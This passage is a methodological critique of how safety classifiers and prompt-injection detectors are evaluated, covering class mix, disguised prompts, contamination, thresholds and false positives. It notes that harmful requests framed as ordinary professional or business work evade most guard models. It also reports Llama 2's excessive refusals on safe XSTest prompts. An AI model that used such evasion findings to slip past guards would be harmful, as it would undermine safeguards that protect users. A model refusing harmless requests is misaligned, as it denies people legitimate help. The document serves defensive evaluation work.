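The public and new sets have very different class mixes. The study's totals are 935 harmful and 510 benign prompts. The new set has 135 harmful and 10 benign, which leaves 800 harmful and 500 benign in the public set. The rows for individual sources in the dataset table add up to 610 benign prompts instead of 510. But a separate table of error rates lists 800 public harmful prompts and 510 benign ones, and the published accuracies also fit those numbers.

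Harmful prompts therefore make up 61.5% of the public set and 93.1% of the new one. This difference can change a filter's accuracy even if the filter ignores its input.

| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 500/1,300 = 38.5% | 10/145 = 6.9% | 31.6 |
| Flags everything | 800/1,300 = 61.5% | 135/145 = 93.1% | −31.6 |

A filter that allows everything has a gap of 31.6 points, though it has learned nothing that could fail to generalise. A filter that flags everything scores 31.6 points higher on the new prompts than on the seen ones, so it would rank first by smallest gap. It would also beat every guard model in the study by more than 40 points on the new prompts.

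Young doesn't report recall separately for the two sets, but the published figures are enough to bound it. Across both sets, Llama-Guard-3-8B correctly classified 204 of 935 harmful prompts (21.8%) and 496 of 510 benign ones (97.3%). It correctly classified 36 of the 145 new prompts (24.8%). The only missing number is how many of those 36 were benign, which must be between 0 and 10.

- If all 10 new benign prompts are among the 36, the model caught 26 of the 135 new harmful prompts (19.3%) and 178 of the 800 public ones (22.3%). Recall fell by 3.0 points.
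- If none of them are, it caught 36 new harmful prompts (26.7%) and 168 public ones (21.0%). Recall rose by 5.7 points.

The first case is more likely, because the model passes nearly all benign text. Either way, the reported 26.2-point gap in accuracy corresponds to a small change in recall. The formula for the class mix, 0.316 × (0.973 − 0.218), predicts 23.8 of the 26.2 points.

The table shows the same calculation for the other models. Only the first column of figures comes from Young. A negative number in the last column means that recall rose.

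| Guard model | Reported gap in accuracy | Recall, public | Recall, new | Fall in recall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | −4 to 5 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% | 3 to 12 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0 to 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% | 31 to 40 |
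| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% | 18 to 27 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% | 22 to 31 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 53 to 62 |

For these eight models, the correct answers on the two sets add up exactly to the total implied by the overall results. WildGuard-7B is missing because its totals differ by about five prompts. Young's table of gaps doesn't include the tenth model, a community version of Llama Guard that lets almost everything through.

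The difference in class mix explains nearly all of the gap for Llama-Guard-3-8B, most of it for ShieldGemma-9B and very little for Qwen3Guard-8B, which still loses well over half of its recall. Comparing the models by change in recall also changes their order. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and Llama-Guard-3-1B may be better choices against new attacks because their gaps are small, but Llama-Guard-3-8B's recall is just as stable as theirs. This stability doesn't make Llama-Guard-3-8B a good choice, because it misses about four in five harmful prompts in both sets and so had little recall to lose.

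These recall figures credit a model only for answers that Young's program could read as a clear verdict, which affects some models a lot. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B labelled 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly and allowed only 12.5%, so about 38% of its answers to harmful prompts apparently counted as neither. In some of those, the model acted as a chatbot and did what the prompt asked. If an operator blocked any text that didn't get a clear "safe", the model's recall would be much higher than 50%.

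For Qwen3Guard-8B, it is unclear how the third verdict, "controversial", was scored. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, this verdict is for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application, which fits many of the new prompts. Young mentions reading "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts in this format but doesn't mention "controversial". If the program treated "controversial" answers as unreadable or as safe, part of the model's fall in recall comes from the scoring. The effect could be large, as it was in Harsh and colleagues' comparison. Anyone with the saved answers could measure it by counting how many were "controversial" in each set.

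Reporting recall and FPR separately for each set is the simplest protection against a gap caused by the class mix. If a single figure is necessary, balanced accuracy, the average of recall and 1 − FPR, gives both classes equal weight whatever their share. A filter that allows everything then scores 50% on both of Young's sets, and so does one that flags everything. However, the new set has only 10 benign prompts, too few to estimate its FPR precisely, and even the recall figures have a wide margin of error.

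### Harder prompts

Young wrote most of the new prompts to be less explicit than the public ones. They present a harmful request as ordinary professional work, such as research or a business task, and avoid openly harmful words. Recall could therefore fall on the new set because the prompts are new or because most of them are disguised.

The study's error rates, which combine the answers of nine models, suggest that the disguise explains the gap. The models were wrong on 9% to 28% of JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests, depending on the topic. In the five categories of disguised prompts, they were wrong on 77% to 97%.

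These five categories contain 105 of the 145 new prompts. The other 40 appear to be ten openly dangerous requests, ten direct attempts to override instructions, ten prompts about mental-health crises and the ten benign ones. Young doesn't report how the models did on these 40, but a rough figure can be worked out from the published numbers.

1. The nine models in the table of gaps gave about 477 correct answers to the new prompts, out of 9 × 145 = 1,305.
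2. The error rates for the five disguised categories leave room for about 145 correct answers out of 9 × 105 = 945, or 15%.
3. The remaining 332 correct answers must belong to the other 40 prompts. That is 332 out of 360, or 92%.

The 92% accuracy figure could be far off, because the table of error rates doesn't name its nine models and gives a higher error rate on benign text than the main results imply. But even after large corrections for these problems, accuracy stays above 50%, compared with 15% or a little more on the disguised prompts. All 145 prompts were equally new, so newness can't be the main reason for the errors.

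Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The annotators agreed closely on the new prompts, with a kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). That shows they applied the same standard, but the guard models' policies may set a different one. At least one of the published examples is a general question about security that many policies would allow.

The worst results came on the 28 prompts with a business framing. The nine models gave about eight correct answers out of 252, and Llama-Guard-3-1B seems to have given seven of them. The models come from several companies and had different training data, so if each had overfitted to its own data, they would probably have failed on somewhat different prompts. Nearly all of them failed on the same ones, so it is more likely that the prompts are hard to recognise or that their labels are debatable.

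If the labels are right, a guard that misses two-thirds of disguised requests is weak whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model that has overfitted to public benchmarks needs more varied training data. If the prompts carry too little information to show what the user wants, more training will mostly produce false alarms.

Researchers could test whether disguise or newness causes the gap by writing new prompts in the plain style of JailbreakBench and rewriting some public requests in the disguised style. High recall on the new plain prompts and low recall on the disguised public ones would mean that the disguise causes the gap. If recall is also low on the new plain prompts, the model depends on having been trained on the same prompts it is tested on, or very similar ones.

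Researchers need a further test to tell whether disguised prompts are inherently hard or the model hasn't learned to recognise them. An untuned base model is one control for difficulty, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison. With an open-weight guard model, researchers can also fine-tune a copy on some of the disguised prompts and on harmless prompts in the same style, then test it on the rest. If recall rises sharply and false alarms don't, the prompts were learnable, and the original model's low recall was a failure to generalise.

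### A test outside the model's job

The same score can have a different meaning if the test requires a kind of detection that the model doesn't offer. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) presents a small detector and compares it with seven other models. One of these, ProtectAI v2 from the security company Protect AI, had an F1 of 1.000 on Neves and colleagues' own 50-item test set, which overlaps with public data, and 0.000 on JailbreakBench. They read this as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise to attacks published after the detector's release.

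The JailbreakBench test contains no attacks of the type that ProtectAI v2 detects. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes 100 requests for harmful content and 100 benign requests on the same topics. One harmful request is for a business plan for a fake charity, and its benign counterpart is a question about businesses that have misused donations. The harmful requests are stated plainly, with no attempt to override a system's instructions.

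ProtectAI v2 detects prompt injection, in which untrusted text tries to take over an application's instructions. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* warns that the model doesn't detect jailbreaks, which try to get around a language model's safety training. Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard* explains that the company removed most jailbreaks from the training data because it wanted a separate classifier for them. A plain request for harmful content is neither an injection nor a jailbreak. Under Protect AI's definitions, the right label for all 200 prompts is "no injection".

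The detector gave the negative label to all 100 harmful requests and, based on the reported false positive rate of 1%, to 99 of the 100 benign ones. Under the detector's own label definitions, 199 of the 200 answers were correct. The F1 is still 0, because the test counts harmful requests as the positive class and the detector flagged none of them.

The F1 of 0.000 also depends on the threshold. Neves and colleagues describe the F1 scores in their comparison as maxima over a range of thresholds. But half of the prompts in this test are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything gives an F1 of 0.667. Three of the eight models score below that, so the search must have missed part of the range for at least those three. The detector with the F1 of 0.000 has an AUC of 0.600, so its scores still ranked harmful requests slightly above benign ones. The team's own detector has an F1 of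 0.714, less than 5 points above a filter that flags everything.

The dates don't support the claim about later attacks either. Chao and colleagues' public JailbreakBench leaderboard has an entry from 2 April 2024. Protect AI uploaded a version of its model on 22 April, which must be in the same year, so the JailbreakBench requests were probably public first. Forty-five of the 100 requests came from older public collections.

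None of this shows that ProtectAI v2 generalises well to new injections. The company reports a recall of 99.7% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it didn't train on. *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* reports a much lower figure. It is the model card for a version that another developer, astoreyai, fine-tuned on deepset, a public collection of injections. The results on deepset's test split before and after fine-tuning are below, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

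| Version | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 22/60 = 36.7% | 0/56 |
| Fine-tuned on deepset | 49/60 = 81.7% | 1/56 |

The prompts are the same in both rows, so difficulty and class mix can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning on similar examples raised recall by 45 points and added one false alarm. This is much better evidence of a failure to generalise than the F1 of 0 on JailbreakBench, because the prompts were learnable and most are of the kind the model is meant to detect. The comparison isn't perfect, since some of the deepset prompts are in German and ProtectAI v2 is meant only for English.

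Scope affects Young's results as well. About 700 of the 800 public harmful prompts are jailbreaks, and Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for jailbreaks while the fourteen categories of Llama Guard 3 do not. The Qwen Team reports an F1 of 99.0 for Llama-Guard-3-8B on HarmBench's plain harmful requests, which implies a recall of about 98%. If the model did nearly as well on the 100 plain requests in Young's public set, it caught only about one in nine of the jailbreaks. Its low recall on public prompts may therefore reflect its policy more than its skill. Qwen3Guard's recall on these prompts is high partly because most of them are jailbreaks, which it was trained to flag. When its recall falls on the new prompts, the test has also shifted from jailbreaks to requests that its policy may or may not cover.

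A classifier's name doesn't reliably show which attacks it covers. ProtectAI v2 and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are both small classifiers sold as protection against prompt attacks, but Meta's also covers jailbreaks, according to the model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*.

Testers can find scope problems before running the model by relabelling a sample of the test set under the model's own policy. If many labels change, the score on those prompts reflects a difference between the two policies. Testers can then compute recall only on the prompts that the model's policy covers. For ProtectAI v2, that would mean comparing injections similar to those in its training data with injections that use new wording or formats. Lower recall on the new injections would show a failure to generalise within the model's policy.

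### Test prompts in the training data

The last alternative, contamination, raises the seen score. If a classifier trained on the prompts in a public test set, it may recognise them but not new prompts of the same type. The gap then shows that the seen score was inflated, and the classifier's performance on new examples of familiar harms remains unknown.

Public test sets do get into training data. Developers of other detectors have trained on two of the sources of Young's public prompts. Protect AI used the jackhhao collection of jailbreaks, and Neves and colleagues trained a version of GuardNet on jailbreaks that the TrustAIRLab project collected online. Young tested neither detector, but the developers of the ten that Young did test could easily have done the same.

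A developer with access to the training data can search it for copies of test items, usually by comparing n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a typical procedure for a family of open language models. The developers indexed all the 8-grams in the benchmarks and scanned every training document for matches, giving more weight to rare sequences than to common ones. They required a closer match for short test items than for long ones. They then removed the matching documents, which made up at most 0.026% of any part of the data.

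A small percentage of the training data can cover a whole test set. Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million samples. If 0.01% of them were copies of test prompts, that would be 119 samples, more than the number of harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The percentage of test prompts that have a match in the training data is therefore more useful than the percentage of training samples that match a test prompt.

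Another option is to leave the training data unchanged and remove the matching items from the test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed every test item that shared a 13-gram (a sequence of 13 words) with the training text, then scored its models again. On one corpus this removed 163 items, and the advantage of the training method under study changed only from 2.05 to 2.10 points, so this kind of contamination had not produced the advantage. A 13-word sequence is too long for checking safety prompts. Many plain harmful requests have fewer than 13 words and would pass the check even if the training data included exact copies.

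Finding a match shows that the classifier could have memorised a prompt, but not how much any memorisation raised its score. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compares language models trained on the same text with and without the documents that overlapped with benchmarks. The learning curves stayed close together, and neither version had a consistent advantage.

Finding no match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reworded prompt can share few exact sequences with the original. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for problems that matched benchmark items in content but not in wording. They then ran standard overlap checks on the pairs they found. No single check caught more than 6.5% of the pairs, and all the checks together caught 11% for one coding benchmark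 and 0.6% for another.

In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose by as much on the other half, which had no reworded versions in the training data. Training on text that only shared similar topics had almost no effect. Accuracy did not improve on a related benchmark, but the model was close to guessing on it, so this is weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR. When the researchers added the rewordings at a rate they considered realistic, accuracy on the other half was still 10 to 11 points higher than without them.

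The result comes from reasoning and coding tests for language models, and the effect on a safety classifier could be larger or smaller. But it suggests a risk in splitting a public test set in half and treating one half as unseen. If the classifier was trained on reworded prompts from the first half, its score on the second half may rise too, without a similar gain on other datasets.

Translation creates the same problem, since a check for matching English words won't find a prompt translated into Korean. The Qwen Team translated its training samples into 15 additional languages. It also had language models write new prompts from a set of seed examples, but its description of the data doesn't name the collections the seeds came from, so outsiders can't tell whether any came from JailbreakBench. If some did, the training data may contain reworded and translated versions of those prompts even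 if it doesn't contain the originals.

Readers can rarely check what data a released guard model was trained on, though PIGuard is an exception because its training data is public. It is even harder to check what text the underlying language model saw in pretraining. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that public injection datasets such as deepset and BIPIA are in the pretraining data of any modern detector built on a foundation model. Seeing a prompt in pretraining should help a classifier less than training on it with the label attached, but public datasets often include their labels, so the model may have seen those too.

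Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, propose that researchers state "unknown" when they can't establish whether a model was trained on a test. They also note that keeping a test set private prevents only direct copying. A private test built from public material can still overlap with training data, and so can new items that follow a familiar template. JailbreakBench also reuses public material. Eighteen of its 100 harmful requests come from AdvBench, so a classifier trained on AdvBench has already seen those requests even if it was not trained on JailbreakBench.

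Researchers who don't have the training data can test for memorised wording by rewriting the test prompts without changing their meaning or correct label. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the types of rewriting before scoring anything, then reporting the scores on both versions. A drop in score larger than chance would explain is evidence of a problem, but the classifier may have learned the style of the whole dataset, as the probes in Wang and colleagues' experiment apparently did, rather than the individual prompts.

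Fresh prompts written in the style of the public test set can separate these two possibilities. The writers would match the topics, length, explicitness and class mix of the public prompts and change only the requests. A classifier that relies on the dataset's style would do equally well on both sets, but one that had memorised the public prompts would do worse on the fresh ones.

Young didn't run such a test and acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. The combined results for the nine models don't suggest that contamination was widespread, since the models were wrong on about 55% of the public jailbreaks, many of which had been online since 2022 or 2023. Qwen3Guard-8B could be an exception, because it caught about 90% of the public harmful prompts. If it also caught about 90% of fresh prompts in the same style, memorisation could explain almost none of its 53- to 62-point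 fall in recall.

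## False positives on benign inputs

With only 10 benign prompts, Young's new test set could hardly measure false alarms. AILuminate and Do-Not-Answer, which Liu and colleagues used in their policy tests, contain no benign prompts.

Benign text can also be split into seen and unseen kinds. A classifier trained on chat questions may flag an office e-mail or a long contract because its training data had no similar text labeled "benign". Developers who hold out a category of harm and test only on harmful prompts can't detect a rise in false positives.

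### Benign datasets in and out of training

Fomin's benchmark includes five datasets that contain only benign texts, so every error on them is a false positive. Of the five, only the Enron e-mails have an official test split, so only they have both a seen and an unseen false positive rate. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 0.8% of the Enron test e-mails when its training data included other Enron e-mails, and 17.4% when it included none.

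The FPR on the other four datasets was much lower, even though each was also held out (LODO).

| Dataset held out | Contents | Prompts | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | instructions and questions | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | instructions and questions | 9,997 | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | prompt-engineering examples | 1,001 | 4.9% |
| 10k_prompts | varied prompts | 9,924 | 7.6% |
| Enron | office e-mails | 10,000 | 17.4% |

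Dolly and OpenOrca are similar, so when one is held out, the other still supplies benign text of the same kind. When Enron is held out, no similar benign dataset remains. Most of the e-mails left in training are then probably attacks, because the llmail collection is entirely harmful and BIPIA, which includes e-mails, is 95% harmful. As a result, the probe may treat the e-mail format itself as a sign of an attack.

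Fomin doesn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the results of a second classifier, which compares a prompt's activations with the average harmful and average benign activations. This classifier flagged fewer of the benign Enron e-mails than the probe did, only 7.3%, but it also caught fewer of the e-mail attacks in llmail, 34.0% against the probe's 71.4%.

The paper gives two overall figures for the probe's benign FPR, 6.8% and 6.5%. Both follow from the table above. Pooling all the prompts gives about 2,783 false alarms out of 40,922, or 6.8%. Averaging the five rates with equal weight gives

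(0.4 + 2.0 + 4.9 + 7.6 + 17.4) / 5 = 6.5%

An operator can expect either rate only if their traffic has the same mixture. For a company that filters e-mail, the relevant figure is the 17.4%.

Fomin also held out all five benign datasets at once, and the FPR rose from 5.8% to 9.5%. The 5.8% matches neither average, so the true increase may be closer to 3 points than to 3.7. The five datasets contain about 41,000 of the benchmark's roughly 56,000 benign prompts. Without them, the probe learns what benign text looks like only from collections that also contain attacks. Training gives harmful and benign examples equal total weight, so having fewer benign prompts shouldn't by itself make the probe flag more.

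These averages leave out the roughly 15,000 benign prompts in the mixed collections, so the overall FPR covers fairly ordinary benign text. The rate could be higher on benign prompts that people collected alongside attacks. The probe was wrong on 31% of jayavibhav, one of the mixed collections, when that dataset was held out, but Fomin doesn't report how many of those errors were false alarms.

### When attacks are rare

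A small FPR can still produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier's recall is 80%. Fomin's two false positive rates for Enron would then give these results for a million prompts.

| | FPR 0.8% (Enron seen) | FPR 17.4% (Enron unseen) |
|---|---|---|
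| Harmful prompts flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 7,992 | 173,826 |
| Precision | 9.1% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who reads 500 flagged prompts will find about 45 harmful ones in the first case and about two in the second. For half of the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to be about 0.08%, or one false alarm per 1,250 benign prompts.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) evaluated injection detectors at FPRs near that level in *PromptShield*. They used different datasets for training and testing, for both benign and harmful inputs. The benign training text came from collections such as Ultrachat and Alpaca, and the benign test text came from others, including LMSYS, Dolly and a set of Python problems. The first two columns below give their results for the largest version of their detector, which has 8 billion parameters. The other three are calculated from those results,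 assuming one attack in 1,000 inputs.

| FPR | Attacks caught | Caught per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

The detector's AUC is 0.998, yet it misses more than half of the attacks at the strictest setting. AUC also misranks other detectors for use at a low FPR. Meta's first Prompt Guard has a higher AUC than the InjecGuard detector (0.874 versus 0.765), but at an FPR of 1% it catches fewer attacks (12.8% versus 20.4%). AUC averages over every possible FPR, and most of that range is useless to an operator whose traffic is nearly all benign.

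To test the effect of leaving out one kind of benign text, Jacob and colleagues trained a version of the detector without chat prompts. With its threshold set to give an FPR of 0.05% on application text, it flagged 0.32% of the chat prompts. The version trained with chat prompts included flagged 0.06%.

They describe the loss from adding chat to the training data as modest. At an FPR of 1% it was, with recall on application text falling from 96.2% to 95.4%, but at 0.05% recall fell from 70.9% to 53.7%. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on the traffic. If nearly all the benign inputs are chat and one input in 1,000 is an attack, precision is about 47% with chat in the training data and 18% without it. A developer whose application never receives chat would do better to leave it out of the training data.

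### Three ways to set the threshold

The recall reported on unseen text depends on which data the developers used to choose the classifier's threshold.

| Threshold | Familiar benign text flagged | Unfamiliar benign text flagged | Unfamiliar harmful text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1% | 12% | 70% |
| 0.85 | 0.1% | 1% | 40% |

With a frozen threshold, the developers proceed as an operator would.

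1. They score benign validation text from familiar sources.
2. They pick the threshold that flags an acceptable share of it. For a target of 1%, that is 0.30.
3. They keep 0.30 and run the classifier on the unfamiliar text.
4. They report both rates from that run, a recall of 70% and an FPR of 12%.

It would be wrong to report a recall of 70% at an FPR of 1%, because the 1% applies only to the familiar text.

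To re-tune the threshold, developers choose the one that works best on the labelled unfamiliar text. This leaks information from the test, because the threshold then depends on the test labels. The result is still useful as a best case. If it is much better than the result with the frozen threshold, an operator could recover much of the lost performance by labelling some examples of the new text and adjusting the threshold. To estimate that gain fairly, developers can choose the threshold on one half of the unfamiliar text and measure performance on the other half.

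Developers can compare classifiers at a matched FPR by setting each one's threshold to flag the same share of the same benign text, and then comparing recall. At a matched FPR of 1% on the unfamiliar text, the classifier above has a recall of 40%. Matching prevents a classifier from ranking higher just because it flags more text. But developers usually set the thresholds on the test's own benign text, so the FPRs may not match on other text. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the evaluation data, acknowledge that they should have used the validation data, and recommend that others do so.

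In Fomin's appendix on calibration, re-tuning the threshold from the default of 0.5 to the best value, 0.01, raised F1 across all the held-out datasets from 0.793 to 0.848. The default lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and by less than one point on jayavibhav and safeguard. The paper doesn't give the FPR at 0.01, but it can't be lower than the 6.8% at 0.5. Such a low threshold maximises F1 because 47% of the benchmark is harmful. In traffic with one attack in 1,000, the same threshold could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

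Raising the classification threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the FPR from 6.8% to 3.7%. It also lowered recall from 71.2% to 59.5% on jailbreaks and from 66.7% to 53.1% on indirect injections.

### Thresholds frozen on one dataset

Biswas's results show how much the FPR can change under a frozen threshold. His threshold flagged 1% of the benign prompts in deepset. Besides the three released detectors, he tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, asking this general language model whether each input contained an injection. The table shows the share of benign text that each flagged.

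| Detector | Threshold | deepset prompts | jackhhao prompts | E-mails and tables | NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.028 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.004 | 1.0% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.021 | 1.0% | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | not given | 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

On datasets other than deepset, false positive rates range from a tenth of the target to 46 times the target, and no single kind of text is the hardest for every detector. ProtectAI v2 flags almost none of the benign prompts in jackhhao, a collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. Protect AI used that collection in training, so the detector may have already seen these prompts.

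On the e-mails and tables, ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of the benign documents but only 31% of the documents with a hidden instruction to change the model's behaviour. Its AUC was 0.424, slightly worse than random, so a different threshold wouldn't help. The judge missed 80.5% of the same attacks, but its AUC was 0.909 and its FPR was far below the 1% target. Its threshold was too high for this kind of text, so an operator with some labelled documents could lower it and catch many more attacks.

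Biswas focuses on how confident the detectors are when they miss an attack. He defines severity as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's score. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and kind of attack, and he concludes that detectors are nearly certain when they miss.

Most of that result follows from the thresholds. A missed attack scores below the threshold, and the three released detectors have thresholds of 0.028 or lower, so their severity can't be less than 0.972, whatever the attacks are.

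The larger Prompt Guard 2 gives documents with hidden scams or misinformation an average score of about 0.09, counting both caught and missed attacks. It caught 78% of these attacks at its frozen threshold of 0.004. At the usual threshold of 0.5 it could have caught at most 19%, since a larger share of scores above 0.5 would have pushed the average above 0.09. Its good recall therefore depends on an extremely low threshold, which also flags 14.5% of the harmless documents.

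Confident misses matter when an operator uses the score for more than a yes-or-no decision. If the operator sends only borderline inputs to human reviewers, such as those that score between 0.3 and 0.7, no reviewer will see an attack that scores 0.002.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, can hide this problem. It measures the average gap between a detector's scores and the true share of attacks among inputs with similar scores. For Prompt Guard 2 on these documents it is 0.062, which looks good, but on the attacks alone it is 0.907. Of the 838 documents, 60 contain an attack, so even the worst possible score on every attack would add only about 0.07 to the overall figure.

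Thresholds don't carry over between versions of a product. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the first Prompt Guard's threshold to 0.99988 to bring its false positive rate to 1% on their data. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, Biswas reached the same rate on deepset with a threshold of 0.004.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

Fomin compares his probe with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B. At the default threshold the probe flags 6.8% of benign prompts, while the others flag 0.4%, 3.0% and 4.4% respectively, so he also adjusts the probe's threshold to match each of these rates. The table gives the share of attacks caught. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 can't represent the tool descriptions in InjecAgent, so they have no score for attacks in tool output.

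| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, FPR 0.4% | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, FPR 3.0% | Judge | Probe, FPR 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Attacks in tool output | – | 24.3% | – | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
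| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

At its default threshold, the probe catches 66.7% of indirect injections, compared with 37.3% for Prompt Guard 2. When the probe is matched to Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate (FPR), it catches only 20.5% and also falls behind on jailbreaks and password extraction. According to the paper's introduction, the probe leads all three systems on indirect attacks at matched FPR, but Prompt Guard 2 is ahead in the paper's own table.

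The probe's lead over Llama Guard 3 and the judge on indirect injections is large enough that some error wouldn't erase it, but the smaller differences are less reliable. The paper gives the probe's recall on indirect injections as both 53.1% at an FPR of 3.7% and 60.4% at an FPR of 3.0%. A single threshold can't produce both results, and a stricter threshold can't explain the second, because making a threshold stricter can't raise recall. The comparison is also unequal, because the benign text was unseen for the probe, but people outside Meta can't easily tell whether it was unseen for Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3.

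Two further detectors in the paper make opposite errors. ProtectAI v2 flags only 4.2% of benign prompts, but it catches 8.0% of indirect injections and none of the plain harmful requests, which it was not built to detect. The detector from the company deepset catches at least 96.6% of each type of attack, but it flags 82.4% of benign prompts. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 0.12% of its flags would be correct even with perfect recall, compared with 0.1% if inputs were flagged at random.

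Rewording a judge's instructions can also change the errors it makes. Fomin tested four prompts for the Llama-3.1-8B judge on a sample of indirect injections and benign text.

| Judge prompt | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

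The last prompt gave by far the highest recall, but with it the judge also flagged 40.6% of OpenOrca and 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless e-mails, which a paper that reported only recall would not show. Rewording the prompt can reduce both kinds of error, as naming indirect injection more than doubled recall and also reduced false alarms. The probe's recall was 68.2% at an FPR of 3.4%, higher than the judge's recall with worked examples at nearly the same FPR.

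Fomin treats each judge prompt as a fixed point that an operator can't adjust smoothly, but Biswas got an adjustable score from his judge by comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No".

### Harmless text that resembles harmful text

Most benign prompts are easy to recognise, so a low FPR on them is weak evidence that a classifier handles hard ones well. Hard benign inputs share words, a topic or a format with harmful text, and researchers have built several test sets of them.

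*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, such as killing a Python process. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or private details of a fictional character. *XSTest* also includes 200 clearly unsafe prompts, made by small edits to the safe ones, such as changing killing a process to killing a person. These are needed to detect a model that approves everything, since it would get a perfect score on the safe prompts.

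Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest to test whether chat models refuse too much, and their results are now mostly of historical interest. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts about harmless contexts such as video games. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words, and a safety classifier can have the same fault.

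XSTest is small because people wrote it by hand. *OR-Bench* (2024) uses an automated pipeline to produce many more prompts of this kind. It counts a refusal as excessive if the model could have given a safe and helpful answer. In one of its borderline examples, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The wording and topic match a harmful request, and only the stated purpose differs. The correct label for such a prompt depends on the classifier's policy, so testers should check these labels before they count a flag as a false positive.

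Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject for injection detectors. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, and computed for each word w

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank in the benign text and R_m is its rank in the attacks. If "ignore" ranked 2,000th in the benign text and 15th in the attacks (invented numbers), the difference would be 1,985, which marks it as typical of attacks. After a language model and three people had filtered the list, GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences around the remaining words. A third of the sentences contain one such word, a third contain two and a third contain three.

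The table converts Li and Liu's accuracy figures into error rates.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary benign text | FPR, NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

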